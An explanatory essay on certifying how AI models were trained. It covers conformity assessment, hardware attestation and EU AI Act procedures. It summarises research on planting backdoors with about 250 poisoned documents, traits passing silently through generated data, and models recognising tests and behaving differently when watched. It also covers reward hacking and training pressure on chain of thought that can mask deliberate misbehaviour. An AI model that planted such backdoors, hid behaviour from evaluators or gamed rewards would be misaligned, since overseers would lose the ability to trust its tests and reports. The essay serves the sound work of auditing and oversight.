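# Can Outside Assessors Certify How an AI Model Was Trained?

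## What are conformity assessment, attestation and the training stage?

Conformity assessment is the practice of demonstrating that something meets stated requirements. Governments, laboratories and private certifiers use it in many fields. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives examples that include meat, radio transmitters, amusement rides and the skills of food-safety workers. Some lawmakers and researchers want to extend the practice to the training of AI models, the stage at which a developer turns data and computing power into a working system. The developer would make a statement about how it built a model, and an outsider would check it, so the public would not have to rely on the developer's word alone. This is difficult because training is usually over before the public hears of the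 model, and the statement concerns what a company did on its own machines months earlier.

### The steps, with a bicycle helmet

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) enforces a safety standard for every helmet sold for cycling. In the main test described in CPSC's *Bicycle Helmets Business Guidance*, a laboratory straps the helmet to a dummy head and drops them onto an anvil. The acceleration measured inside the head must never exceed 300 g, or 300 times the acceleration of gravity. That limit is a *specified requirement*, the standard term for a stated need or expectation. The helmet model is the *object* of the assessment, the thing to which the requirement applies.

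The vocabulary comes from ISO and the IEC, two international standards organisations. ISO (2025), a draft guide to running assessment schemes, repeats the current definitions and divides assessment into functions. The first is selection, which means deciding what to examine. For the helmet, that means at least eight samples of each size of each model. The laboratory keeps two at room temperature, chills two to about −15 °C, heats two to about 50 °C and leaves two under water.

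The next stage is determination, the gathering of evidence. The laboratory drops four of the helmets four times each, on flat and rounded anvils, and the other four once each on an anvil shaped like a kerb. The helmet fails if any sample gives a reading above 300 g. This is testing, which measures a characteristic by a fixed procedure. Evidence can also come from inspection, in which an examiner looks at a design, product, process or installation and may rely on professional judgement. A third source is an audit, in which someone systematically collects records and statements and compares them with the requirements.

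After a test or inspection, somebody still has to review the evidence, ask whether it was suitable and sufficient, and decide whether it shows that the object meets the requirement. ISO treats this decision as the defining act of conformity assessment. *Attestation* means issuing a statement based on that decision. Carnahan and Phelps point out that neither a test nor an inspection includes an attestation. On a helmet, the attestation is a label declaring that the helmet complies, with the maker's name and enough information to trace the production lot.

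A test result applies only to the helmets that the laboratory dropped, but the label covers thousands more. Extending the result to those helmets assumes that the factory makes them all alike, which is why makers of certified goods often face repeat checks, called surveillance. The label also doesn't guarantee safety, and the same helmet must carry a warning that no helmet can protect against every impact. Carnahan and Phelps similarly point out that a standard that covers the electrical safety of a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element cannot give anyone confidence in the pot.

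### Who assesses, and what they assess

The ISO vocabulary classifies assessments by the assessor's relation to the object being assessed. The object's provider carries out a first-party assessment. Someone with a user's interest in the object, such as a buyer or a regulator who protects consumers, carries out a second-party assessment. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object. The first-party category is broader than in everyday speech, and includes investors in the object and consultants whom the provider hires and controls. It would probably also include a cloud company that owns a stake in an AI developer and checks the developer's computing logs.

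A first-party attestation is called a *declaration*, and a third-party attestation is called a *certification*. The exception is a third-party attestation about an assessor, which is called an *accreditation*. It is a formal finding that a laboratory or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent. Second-party attestation has no special name.

Helmets show how ordinary usage blurs these terms. According to CPSC's *General Certificate of Conformity*, the maker of an adult's helmet may test it in its own laboratory and then issue a "certificate", which in ISO's terms is a declaration. Children's helmets are listed in CPSC's *Rules Requiring Third-Party Testing and a Children's Product Certificate*, so an outside laboratory has to test them. CPSC's *FAQs Certification and Third Party Testing* explains that the laboratory only supplies results, and the maker, importer or private labeller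 still issues the certificate. This is also a declaration, but it rests on third-party evidence. The laboratory needs accreditation, though CPSC's *Lab Accreditation* allows manufacturers to own the laboratory if it meets extra conditions against undue influence. In the European Union, member states designate "notified bodies" for the third-party part of the work. An AI developer's announcement that its training has passed an independent check may therefore not make clear who gathered the evidence, who made the decision and who signed the statement.

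What is assessed matters as much as who assesses it. Assessing a product means examining the product itself. Assessing a process means examining how people make or do something, although the evidence may include the output. For welding, the ISO draft mentions testing sample welds. A *management system* consists of the policies, roles and procedures by which an organisation pursues its objectives, and a certifier can approve it without examining any particular product. The ISO draft gives the example of a scheme that covers both a company's environmental management and the recycled material in one of its products. Each has its own requirements and method of assessment, and meeting one set of requirements does not show that the company has met the other. Likewise, a certificate for a developer's AI management system is not a finding about any one training run.

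A *training-stage claim*, meaning a developer's statement about how it made a model, fits none of these perfectly. Training is a process, but a large run happens once, so an assessor cannot come back later to watch it being repeated. The current vocabulary does cover such statements, since ISO (2020) included data and claims among its examples of objects when it revised its definitions, alongside products, processes and organisations. For claims, the 2025 draft distinguishes validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible, from verification, which confirms that a claim is true. In its example of verification, an independent assessor checks a company's declared cut in carbon emissions by reviewing documents, sampling the data and visiting sites where necessary. Most training-stage claims call for the same sort of work, because they concern past events and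 the company making the claim holds the main evidence.

### The other meaning of attestation

Chip designers use "attestation" differently, to mean a processor's proof of what software it is running. Some processors can run software inside a *trusted execution environment*, a protected region whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how a processor proves to a distant party what is running there. The processor computes a hash of the region's initial code and configuration, which is a short fingerprint that changes if either of them changes at all. It then signs the fingerprint together with a fresh number sent by the other party, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The other party checks that the signature is genuine and that the fingerprint matches software it already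 trusts. It also checks that the number is the one it sent, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The other party still has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

The result is a measurement, which *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) defines as covering the software loaded at launch. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a way to extend this, in which another key signs any code or data that the machine loads later for training. Even then, a signature can show that the machine loaded a particular file without showing whether the file contained hazardous biology. Someone also has to compare the measurement with a requirement. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the IETF, a body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, assigns this comparison to a separate "verifier",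 which checks the machine's evidence against a policy before anyone relies on it.

In ISO's scheme, the chip's report is evidence, like the accelerometer reading from the helmet test. An assessor's attestation comes afterwards, if at all. To distinguish the two, people usually call the chip's report *hardware attestation* and use *attestation* alone for the assessor's statement.

### How a developer makes a model

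A large language model is a long list of numbers, called *weights*, that determine how it turns input text into output text. Training adjusts these weights, and developers start making decisions before the adjustment begins.

The developer first assembles data. Staff choose which websites to copy, which archives to license, whether to include customers' conversations and how much text to have other models write. They remove duplicates and run filters, which may use simple word lists or smaller models that score each document, and they set the cutoff score for removing a document. They also set the mixture, which is how often the model sees each source. It might see an encyclopaedia several times and a forum only once. These choices leave records such as contracts, invoices, download logs, filter code with its thresholds, and inventories of the final files. Documents rejected by the filters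 leave a trace only if somebody keeps them or a list of them.

*Pretraining* is the first large training run. The model reads a batch of text and predicts each next token (a word or part of a word), then the software measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. This cycle repeats until the model has processed trillions of tokens. The developer decides the model's size and design, the amount and order of the data, the size of each adjustment, and how to respond when the error suddenly jumps, which may include returning to an earlier point and skipping some of the data. The machines record settings, random seeds, error curves and hardware use, and periodically save a *checkpoint*, a complete copy of the current weights.

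The computing power that goes into such a run follows roughly from two of these choices. By a common rule of thumb for standard designs,

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens. Making a prediction takes about two operations per weight per token, and working out the correction takes about four. A model with 100 billion weights that reads 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. An assessor who knows N and D can check a developer's figure for the main run on the back of an envelope, though not its figure for everything else the developer ran.

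*Post-training* turns a model that predicts text into one that answers questions, carries out tasks and declines some requests. Most alignment work, the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend, happens at this stage. In fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a person, a program that runs tests, or another model working from written instructions. Developers choose the tasks, the graders and the instructions. They also choose which parts of the output a grader sees, which matters because many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Post-training records include task sets, instructions to human raters, grader code and logs of scores. Developers tend to explain the reasons for their choices in messages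 and meetings.

During training, the developer accumulates many candidate models, called checkpoints. Staff test them, drop some, perhaps average the weights of several, and choose one to carry forward. This selection leaves evaluation results and, in a careful organisation, a record of which model descended from which. Selection is a form of training because it favours whatever qualities the staff were looking at, but it is easy to overlook since picking a candidate changes no weights.

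At release, the developer fixes a final set of weights, may compress them so that they need less computing power to run, adds standing instructions and outer filters, and publishes documentation. Updates follow, sometimes within weeks. The ISO draft advises that a scheme should specify how much an object can change before it needs a new assessment, and that the statement of conformity should identify its object unambiguously. A model name and production lot are enough to identify a helmet, and the nearest equivalent for an AI model is a fingerprint of the released weights, plus records that connect those weights to the training run the claim describes.

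### Five claims a developer might make

The following claims are invented, but they resemble things that developers, customers and regulators might well want to establish.

1. The developer used no data from a named source, say one newspaper's archive.
2. The developer filtered hazardous biology texts out of the training data.
3. Total training compute stayed under a stated limit.
4. The developer never rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning.
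5. The developer trained the model to follow a published statement of values.

Claims 1 and 4 are negative. A developer can support a positive claim by producing the record of what it did, but a negative claim needs some assurance that the records are complete. Ten thousand clean data files do not rule out another thousand that the assessor never saw. Both claims also have unclear boundaries. Other sites may have quoted the newspaper at length, or the training data may include text generated by another model that was trained on the archive. For written reasoning, training with a grader that is given only final answers still makes the reasoning behind good answers more likely, and a penalty on the total length of a response applies to the reasoning too. A developer could also choose the checkpoint whose reasoning reads best without rewarding anything.

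Read literally, Claim 2 is a positive claim that the developer ran a filter, which filter code and logs could support. Many readers will take it to mean that no hazardous text got through, which is a negative claim and much harder to support. It also depends on someone's judgement of what separates a hazardous text from an ordinary virology textbook.

Claim 3 states a number, so for the main run it is the claim most like the helmet test. But an upper limit is partly a negative claim, because whoever makes it is also claiming that no further computing took place outside the record. It also needs a rule for what counts. If the limit were 10²⁵ operations, the model in the earlier example would pass if only its pretraining counted, but might not if the count included post-training, abandoned runs and the work of other models that wrote its training text.

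Claim 5 is positive and depends on judgement more than any of the other claims. A developer could fairly easily show that it put the document into the training data or gave it to the graders as instructions. Whether that amounts to training the model *to follow* the document depends on how the graders read it, what they did when two of its values conflicted, and how much their scores counted relative to everything else the developer was rewarding. The ISO draft allows general requirements such as "safe to use", but where possible it calls for requirements to be stated as results, in wording that different assessors would apply in the same way, and with limiting values and tolerances, which statements of values rarely include.

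## Why assess training when the finished model can be tested?

To check any of the five sample claims, an assessor must reconstruct past events. Testing the finished model looks much simpler. A laboratory can test a helmet by dropping it, without watching the factory mould the foam. An *outcome-based* assessment like this judges a product by what it does, while a *process-based* assessment judges how it was made. The case for examining AI training draws heavily on industries that control how products are made because tests of the finished product miss too many faults.

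### Welds and sterile drugs

The surest way to measure a weld's strength is to pull it apart, which destroys the weld. ISO's *Quality requirements for fusion welding of metallic materials* calls welding a "special process" because testing cannot always verify the final result, and adds that a weld's quality is "manufactured into the product, not inspected". ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, and AS9100, its aerospace counterpart, apply this idea to any process whose output cannot be verified by later measurement. The certifier LRQA lists heat treatment and coatings as other examples. The aerospace clause, *8.5.1.2 Validation and Control of Special Processes*, requires the manufacturer to set criteria for approving the process, use approved equipment and qualified people, follow specific methods and keep records.

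Cost is often the obstacle to testing a finished product. ISO (2016) applies its rules for welding equipment wherever nobody can "readily or economically" check the output afterwards. Pereira da Cruz (2020), answering a question on a quality-management forum, says a manufacturer could test the effectiveness of sterilisation every time but normally can't afford to.

Controlling the process works in welding because engineers have linked the settings to the strength of the joint. A manufacturer makes trial welds at a given current, speed and temperature, then bends or breaks them. If they hold, the manufacturer has grounds to trust production welds made within the same range of settings. Welders must also renew their own qualifications. One renewal route described by TWI, a British welding institute, requires two of the welder's recent welds to be tested every two years by X-ray, ultrasound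 or destructive testing.

Drug regulators arrived at a similar position by a different route. GaBI Online's *Quality by design in biomanufacturing* (2012) traces the change to the 1970s, when contamination turned up in large bottles of fluid for injection. Some arithmetic shows why testing more bottles was a poor remedy. If each bottle has an independent chance p of contamination, a sample of n bottles includes at least one bad bottle with probability

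1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If one bottle in a thousand is bad, testing 20 bottles will catch the problem about 2% of the time. To catch it 95% of the time, the manufacturer would have to open about 3,000 bottles, and it can't sell opened bottles.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore requires manufacturers to validate the process. A draft of its *Guidance for Industry* on process validation states that inspection and testing alone, whether during manufacture or at the end, cannot adequately assure quality. The final version appeared in January 2011, and BioPharm International's *The New Era of Process Validation* sets out its three stages. The manufacturer designs the process, confirms that the design works at commercial scale, and then keeps monitoring production. FDA treats validation as an enforceable part of good manufacturing practice, and *End Product Testing versus Process Validation*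 describes a warning letter in which the agency refused to accept tests of the final product as proof that a process worked. Both industries kept testing their products and added control of the process.

### The argument applied to AI

Carried over to AI, the argument needs four premises:

1. A finished model can have a serious flaw that affordable tests will probably miss.
2. Some of these flaws come from identifiable events in training.
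3. An assessor can find out whether those events took place.
4. Somebody has shown which training conditions reliably produce a model without such flaws.

With only the first three premises, an assessor could usefully rule out particular known causes of trouble. To treat a well-run process as evidence that the product is sound, as a welding inspector can, the assessor also needs the fourth. Whether assessors can get at the facts of a training run depends on records, law and technology. The other premises are about models themselves, and researchers have been testing them by experiment.

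### 250 documents

A *backdoor* is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Anyone who can put text on the public web may be able to plant one, because developers copy much of the web into their training data. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

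Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, so that a poisoned model would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They then added the trigger to the end of 300 prompts and measured how much less predictable the output became.

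The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where they taught a model to refuse harmful requests unless the request was followed by a trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Without the trigger, the models still behaved normally.

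Random tests of a finished model can miss a rare trigger. If one prompt in a billion contained the trigger, a million random tests would have about a 0.1% chance of including it. Specialists have methods for searching the model for triggers and hidden aims, but none is guaranteed to find them all.

The experiment suggests that an assessor is unlikely to find the poison by reading a sample of the data. If clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, an assessor who read 10,000 random documents from the largest dataset would have about a 1.6% chance of finding a poisoned one. Honest records wouldn't reveal the problem either, since someone else may have planted the poison without the developer's knowledge. An assessor would do better to ask which sources strangers can edit, how the developer screens them, and who can add files to the fine-tuning set, where there are fewer examples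 and each one may have more effect.

Souly and colleagues' findings have limits. One of their backdoors made models produce gibberish, which is a low-stakes behaviour. Another made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. They did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining would survive realistic post-training.

### Traits that pass through clean data

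Developers now train models on a great deal of text that other models wrote, and this text can pass on those models' unwanted traits. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original experiment, by Cloud and colleagues in 2025. The researchers told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any output that mentioned the trait and trained a "student" copy of the same model on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers fine-tuned to misbehave also passed on their misbehaviour through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with unpleasant associations. The researchers called the effect *subliminal learning*.

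Gisler and colleagues tested whether a teacher model's preferences can pass to a student model through ordinary prose. Each teacher had a preference for a particular animal but paraphrased sentences about other subjects, such as microscopes, and a second model discarded any paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning. Training on the paraphrases raised a student's preference for dolphins by 19 points and for eagles by 11. The effect was small for wolves and elephants and not statistically significant for owls. When the teacher that preferred dolphins paraphrased insults to dolphins, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points.

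*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model can pick up harmful behavior from another model's answers even after bad answers are filtered out. The researchers fine-tuned a teacher, a version of Llama with 8 billion weights, on bad answers to medical or sports questions until about 83% of its answers in those fields were harmful but coherent. The teacher then answered unrelated, harmless prompts. The researchers filtered out any bad answers and trained a student, a normal copy of the model, on the rest. The student's rate of harmful answers rose from 6.7% to 57.6%. In another version of the experiment, the student wrote all the text and the teacher only scored each token, yet the rate reached 67.2%. The researchers conclude that the safety of this kind of training depends on the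 teacher's alignment as well as on what the data contain.

Each of these teams detected the inherited trait with a simple test of the student, because they knew which trait to look for. Inspecting the data did not reveal it, so a process-based assessor might have approved the number sequences and the filtered answers. A trait nobody has thought of is harder to detect, and *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) argues that such a trait could escape both behavioural audits and data filters. In that case, it is more useful to ask which models wrote or graded the training data, and how their developers had trained them. Gisler and colleagues likewise suggest tracking where data came from and testing the model that generated it.

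Testing a teacher model may not show how much of a preference it will pass on to a student. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave teachers a preference for bears by training them on invented documents. Teachers trained on documents with the key statements at the end were about as biased as teachers trained on documents with those statements at the start, but they passed on substantially more of the preference. Measuring only the teachers' preferences would not have revealed this difference. Tang and colleagues say that understanding what a teacher passes on requires examining its training data as well.

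They also found that the effect can cross between unrelated models, which earlier work had left in doubt, but it is much weaker. When teacher and student began as the same small model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median gain among those students was 35 points. When teacher and student came from different model families, 14% of students did, and their median gain was 2.5 points. A record of which models contributed to a training run would therefore be most informative where a developer reuses its own models.

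### Tests that a model can recognise

A language model may behave differently in a test than in use, because its output depends on everything in its input, including any signs that the input is a test.

For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among each closed-source developer's models, the newest scored highest. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so the result doesn't show how often models make the distinction unprompted.

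*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Anthropic translated a model's internal activity into words and found signs that the model had recognised a test in about 26% of problems from a standard coding benchmark and under 1% of real conversations. This recognition does not always appear in the model's written reasoning, as Anthropic also reported of its Mythos 5 model in June 2026. The auditor's name might also matter, because Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found that frontier models can behave differently when they infer that the user is a well-known AI researcher. The effects varied considerably between models and individuals.

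Vishwarupe and colleagues define the *evaluation differential* as the gap between how often a behaviour appears in tests (P_T) and in ordinary use (P_D):

ED = P_T − P_D.

In their invented example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the developer states that the rate in use is below 10%. If other evidence puts the differential (the test rate minus the rate in use) at −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%, and the statement is false. They also prove that an average score over mixed contexts cannot be used to detect the differential, because a model that always misbehaves in one setting and never in the other can have the same average as a model that misbehaves half the time in both.

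It is less certain whether real models have gaps like this. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety testing group, in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert misbehaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of tests in which models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of other episodes. But the benchmark found that suspecting a test had no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, a model wrote that refusing to pour a liquid might be the correct behaviour in what looked like a simulated test, then poured it anyway. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews evidence on both sides, including a study in which adding or deleting remarks about being tested had at most small effects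 on the answers of open-weight models.

That review also mentions a finding that a model may behave more safely in tests because it learned about tests from its training data, even when its reasoning never mentions them. A good score could therefore reflect either generally safe behavior or what the model learned about tests, and the training data are an obvious place to look for evidence of which explanation is right. An assessor could ask whether the developer had trained the model on descriptions of the tests or on scenarios resembling them.

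### The case for judging the outcome

People who prefer to judge the finished model can accept nearly all of this. Vishwarupe and colleagues themselves propose improving tests by running the same tasks in test-like and lifelike settings and reporting the results separately. The harm that people worry about comes from what models do. Flaws in a model's training have hurt nobody if the model never helps anyone make a weapon, and a model that does help causes the same harm even if its training was faultless.

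Tests also cost less. An assessor can run thousands of prompts without destroying anything, so the expense that makes welding a special process mostly doesn't apply, and a second assessor can repeat the work later with only access to the model. Testing the result also leaves the choice of method to the developer. If the requirement is that a model must not give usable instructions for a pathogen, the developer can filter the data, train the model to refuse, or invent something better. A requirement to filter the data would favour that technique, perhaps long after a better one exists.

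A model's record in use is also evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It thought that the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened the alignment results, and it noted some minor misbehaviour that the alignment assessment had missed. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, September 2026) quotes the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who has audited about 30 AI companies, as saying that auditors must find ways to sample a model when it does not expect them. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the AI research lab Transluce, objected that sampling real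 use reveals problems only after they have begun. This is a serious weakness for a rare catastrophe, but it matters less for the ordinary failures that make up most complaints.

A training process can also pass inspection and still produce a bad model. Askin and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning a model only on insecure code led it to endorse extremist politics and rule by AI. An assessor checking that dataset for hateful text would have found none. Retraining may also fix a model that was trained badly. When Askin and colleagues retrained their misaligned models on good answers of almost any kind, the rate of harmful answers fell to nearly zero. A rule that disqualified models for their past training would have rejected even these retrained models. However, the near-zero rate is itself a test result and covers only the behaviour the researchers measured.

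Even the pharmaceutical precedent is weaker than it looks. Yang describes the traditional approach to process validation as "compliance-driven". A manufacturer made three consecutive batches that met the standard and declared the process valid. The features it had checked might be poor indicators of the drug's quality, and three good batches didn't establish how likely the next one was to be good. The FDA rewrote its guidance partly to move away from this approach.

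### Does training have a validated link?

Developers can forecast one property of a finished model, its average prediction error, fairly well from its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. A compute limit can therefore serve as a rough proxy for general ability, but it is a poor guide to whether a model will deceive its users or help with a crime.

So far, research on how training affects safety has mostly identified ways to damage a model. Souly and colleagues found roughly how many malicious documents it takes to plant one simple backdoor. Knowing that 250 can be enough does not tell anyone how to make a model that is safe without them. Askin and colleagues showed that misbehaviour learned from bad tutoring spreads further to tutoring on other subjects than to other kinds of task. Even the harmful effects vary widely. Tang and colleagues kept the student model's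 training fixed, changed only the settings used to fine-tune the teacher, and got anything from a slight transfer to a large one. Their models had 160 million weights, small enough to train by the thousand.

Frontier developers cannot test a training process on full-scale trial runs, as welders can with trial welds, because they make each large run once and change the recipe before the next. They can experiment on smaller models and assume that the results carry over, as they did for poisoning in models of up to 13 billion weights, but the larger model may also get round its training in ways the smaller ones could not. In a September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic said that reducing *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly, becomes harder as models advance, and that identifying the most worrying behaviour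 before release remains challenging. At present, therefore, the training process and tests of the finished model are both weak guides.

Training evidence can count against a model more easily than in its favour. If a misaligned model graded the answers of the model being trained, that is a good reason to test the trained model harder or to retrain it. But proof that the developer followed its own procedure exactly is little evidence of how the model turned out, because nobody has shown that the procedure works. An assessor can still use such findings as drug inspectors use batch records, to decide where to look and how far to trust the laboratory's results, as long as nobody treats them as a finding of safety.

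### Claims that matter however the model behaves

Some claims about training matter however the model behaves. A newspaper that wants to know whether a developer copied its archive (Claim 1) has an interest in the copying itself. Testing the model can sometimes provide evidence of copying, but the newspaper could be owed a licence fee even if the model never reproduces a sentence of the archive. The use itself also matters when the data are private medical records, or customers' conversations that a company had promised not to use.

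The compute limit in Claim 3 is partly like this. If a law or an agreement between developers sets the limit, exceeding it is a breach whatever the model does. But such limits are usually based on a guess about dangerous abilities, and testing for those abilities directly may eventually work better.

The biology filter in Claim 2 matters mainly for its effect on what the model knows, which an assessor can test. The filter is more valuable when a developer publishes the weights. Anyone who downloads them can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing, so testing the original model's refusals reveals little about how modified copies will behave, but a model that never learned the material has less of it to reveal. The importance of Claim 5, about the statement of values, depends even more on behaviour. Most users would care little how the developer had used the document if the model reliably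 acted on it. The model's training history becomes useful in situations that no test covers, but only to the extent that training predicts behaviour.

Claim 4, that the developer never rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, matters because assessors read that reasoning to find out why a model did something. Training can make the reasoning look good without changing the behaviour. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses several cases in which Anthropic mistakenly exposed its models' reasoning (the "chain of thought", or CoT) to this training pressure. Redwood, an AI safety research group, warns that observers might then mistake deliberate misbehaviour for an accident, and that later models could partly inherit the problem if their training starts from the affected reasoning. It adds that the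 effect on the conclusions of Anthropic's risk report was limited because the report did not rely heavily on written reasoning. If a developer's safety case does rely on it, an assessor who tests only the finished model would have no easy way of knowing whether the reasoning can still be trusted.

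## What do European conformity assessments examine about training?

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, already makes some training decisions part of the conformity assessment for *high-risk* AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or recognises faces at a distance. The company that develops such a system, or sells it under its own name, is its *provider*. Before selling it in the EU, the provider must show that the system meets a list of requirements, including one on training data.

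These rules do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the official text, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

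### Data, design and management

Article 10 of the Act governs the data used to develop and test a high-risk system. The amended Act, reproduced in full in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), distinguishes three kinds: training data adjust the model, validation data help the developer tune its settings, and testing data independently measure its performance. For all three, the provider must keep track of where the data came from, how staff labelled and cleaned them, what staff assumed they measured, and what is missing. It must also look for biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination, and act on what it finds. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, given the system's purpose and the people it will affect.

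The Act sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative", so standards and the assessor's judgement determine what qualifies. Article 10 is also more about the quality of the data than about permission to use it. A provider could probably satisfy the article with a newspaper archive that it had no right to copy, although the provider's records of where the data came from would be useful evidence about Claim 1.

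Providers may have to delete some evidence before an assessor arrives. To find out whether a system works worse for one ethnic group, a provider may need data on ethnicity, which European privacy law protects. The Omnibus lets providers use such data if nothing else would work, but they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. They keep a record of why they needed the data, but an assessor who wanted to repeat the bias check might have to collect new data.

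The provider must also write technical documentation covering the items listed in Annex IV of the Act. These include the development steps, any ready-made models from other companies, the computing resources used, and datasheets on how the provider obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned its training data. The provider must explain its key design choices and assumptions, and state what it designed the system to optimise for. If it used reinforcement learning, that explanation should cover what the grader rewarded, which is the closest the high-risk rules come to examining an alignment decision. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which assessors must accept.

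Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system with written procedures for controlling the design, for testing before, during and after development, and for handling data from acquisition to retention. The provider must also set out who is accountable for what. In ISO vocabulary, Article 17 concerns the organisation's management system, while Article 10 and Annex IV concern a particular product and how the provider made it.

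### Self-assessment or a notified body

Article 43 determines who carries out the conformity assessment. Under the internal control procedure in Annex VI, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, and whether its design and development process matches that documentation. The procedure in Annex VII involves a notified body.

| What the provider is selling | Procedure | Does an outsider check the training data before sale? |
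|---|---|---|
| Biometric system that fully follows official EU standards | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider chooses | Only if the provider chooses Annex VII |
| Biometric system where those standards are missing or only partly followed | Annex VII | Yes, where relevant |
| System for another listed use, such as hiring, education or credit | Annex VI | No |
| AI in a product with its own safety law, such as a medical device | The product's usual procedure, with parts of Annex VII | Depends on the product |
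| General-purpose model, such as a large language model | None | No |

For products with their own safety laws, the Omnibus somewhat broadened the assessment of AI. The original Act added Annex VII's rules on access to data and models to the product's usual procedure. The amended Article 43 also adds an assessment of the quality management system and later surveillance. But under the amended article, a manufacturer need not choose a third-party procedure merely because its product contains high-risk AI. If the product's own law lets manufacturers that follow official standards assess their own products, the manufacturer keeps that option, provided it also follows official standards or specifications covering all the Act's requirements for the AI.

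### A stadium camera, from application to certificate

Suppose a company wants to sell football stadiums a system that compares the faces of people at the gates with photographs of banned supporters, and that privacy law allows this. The system is high-risk because it performs remote biometric identification, and without a full set of standards to follow, the company has to use the Annex VII procedure. It may choose its notified body, but if the system were for the police, a public market surveillance authority would do that body's job.

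Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the application includes the technical documentation, the quality management documents and a list of the other AI systems under the same management system. The company also declares in writing that it has not made the same application to another notified body, so it can't apply to several at once and keep the most favourable answer.

The notified body first judges the quality management system against Article 17. It might ask for the procedure for approving a new source of photographs, then check whether staff followed it for the sources in the datasheet. It must give the company its decision and the reasons for it.

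Next, the assessor examines the technical documentation for the camera system. Where relevant, and as far as its work requires, it gets "full access" to the training, validation and testing data, if necessary through a secure remote connection. Suppose the company trained the system on four million photographs of 100,000 people and claims that it wrongly flags fewer than one visitor in 1,000 in every age group. The assessor can count how many older people appear in the data, relabel a sample to estimate how often the labels are wrong, and check whether any people appear in both the training and testing photographs, since that overlap would make the test too easy.

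The assessor might find that the testing photographs include only 500 women over 60. The system flagged none of them wrongly, but if its true error rate for that group were 0.6%, six times the claimed limit, the chance of seeing no errors would still be

(1 − 0.006)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

Ruling out an error rate above 0.1% with the same confidence would require testing about 3,000 women without an error. Under Annex VII, the notified body can demand more evidence or further tests, and it must run adequate tests itself if it isn't satisfied with the company's.

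Access to the model is harder to get. The notified body must need it to judge conformity, must have exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient, and must give reasons for its request. Access is also subject to trade secret and intellectual property law. In the stadium case, the assessor could probably settle its doubts by photographing more women, so a request for the weights would be hard to justify. An assessor that did qualify would get access to "the training and trained models" and their relevant parameters. That phrase is unclear but could plausibly include checkpoints as well as the final weights.

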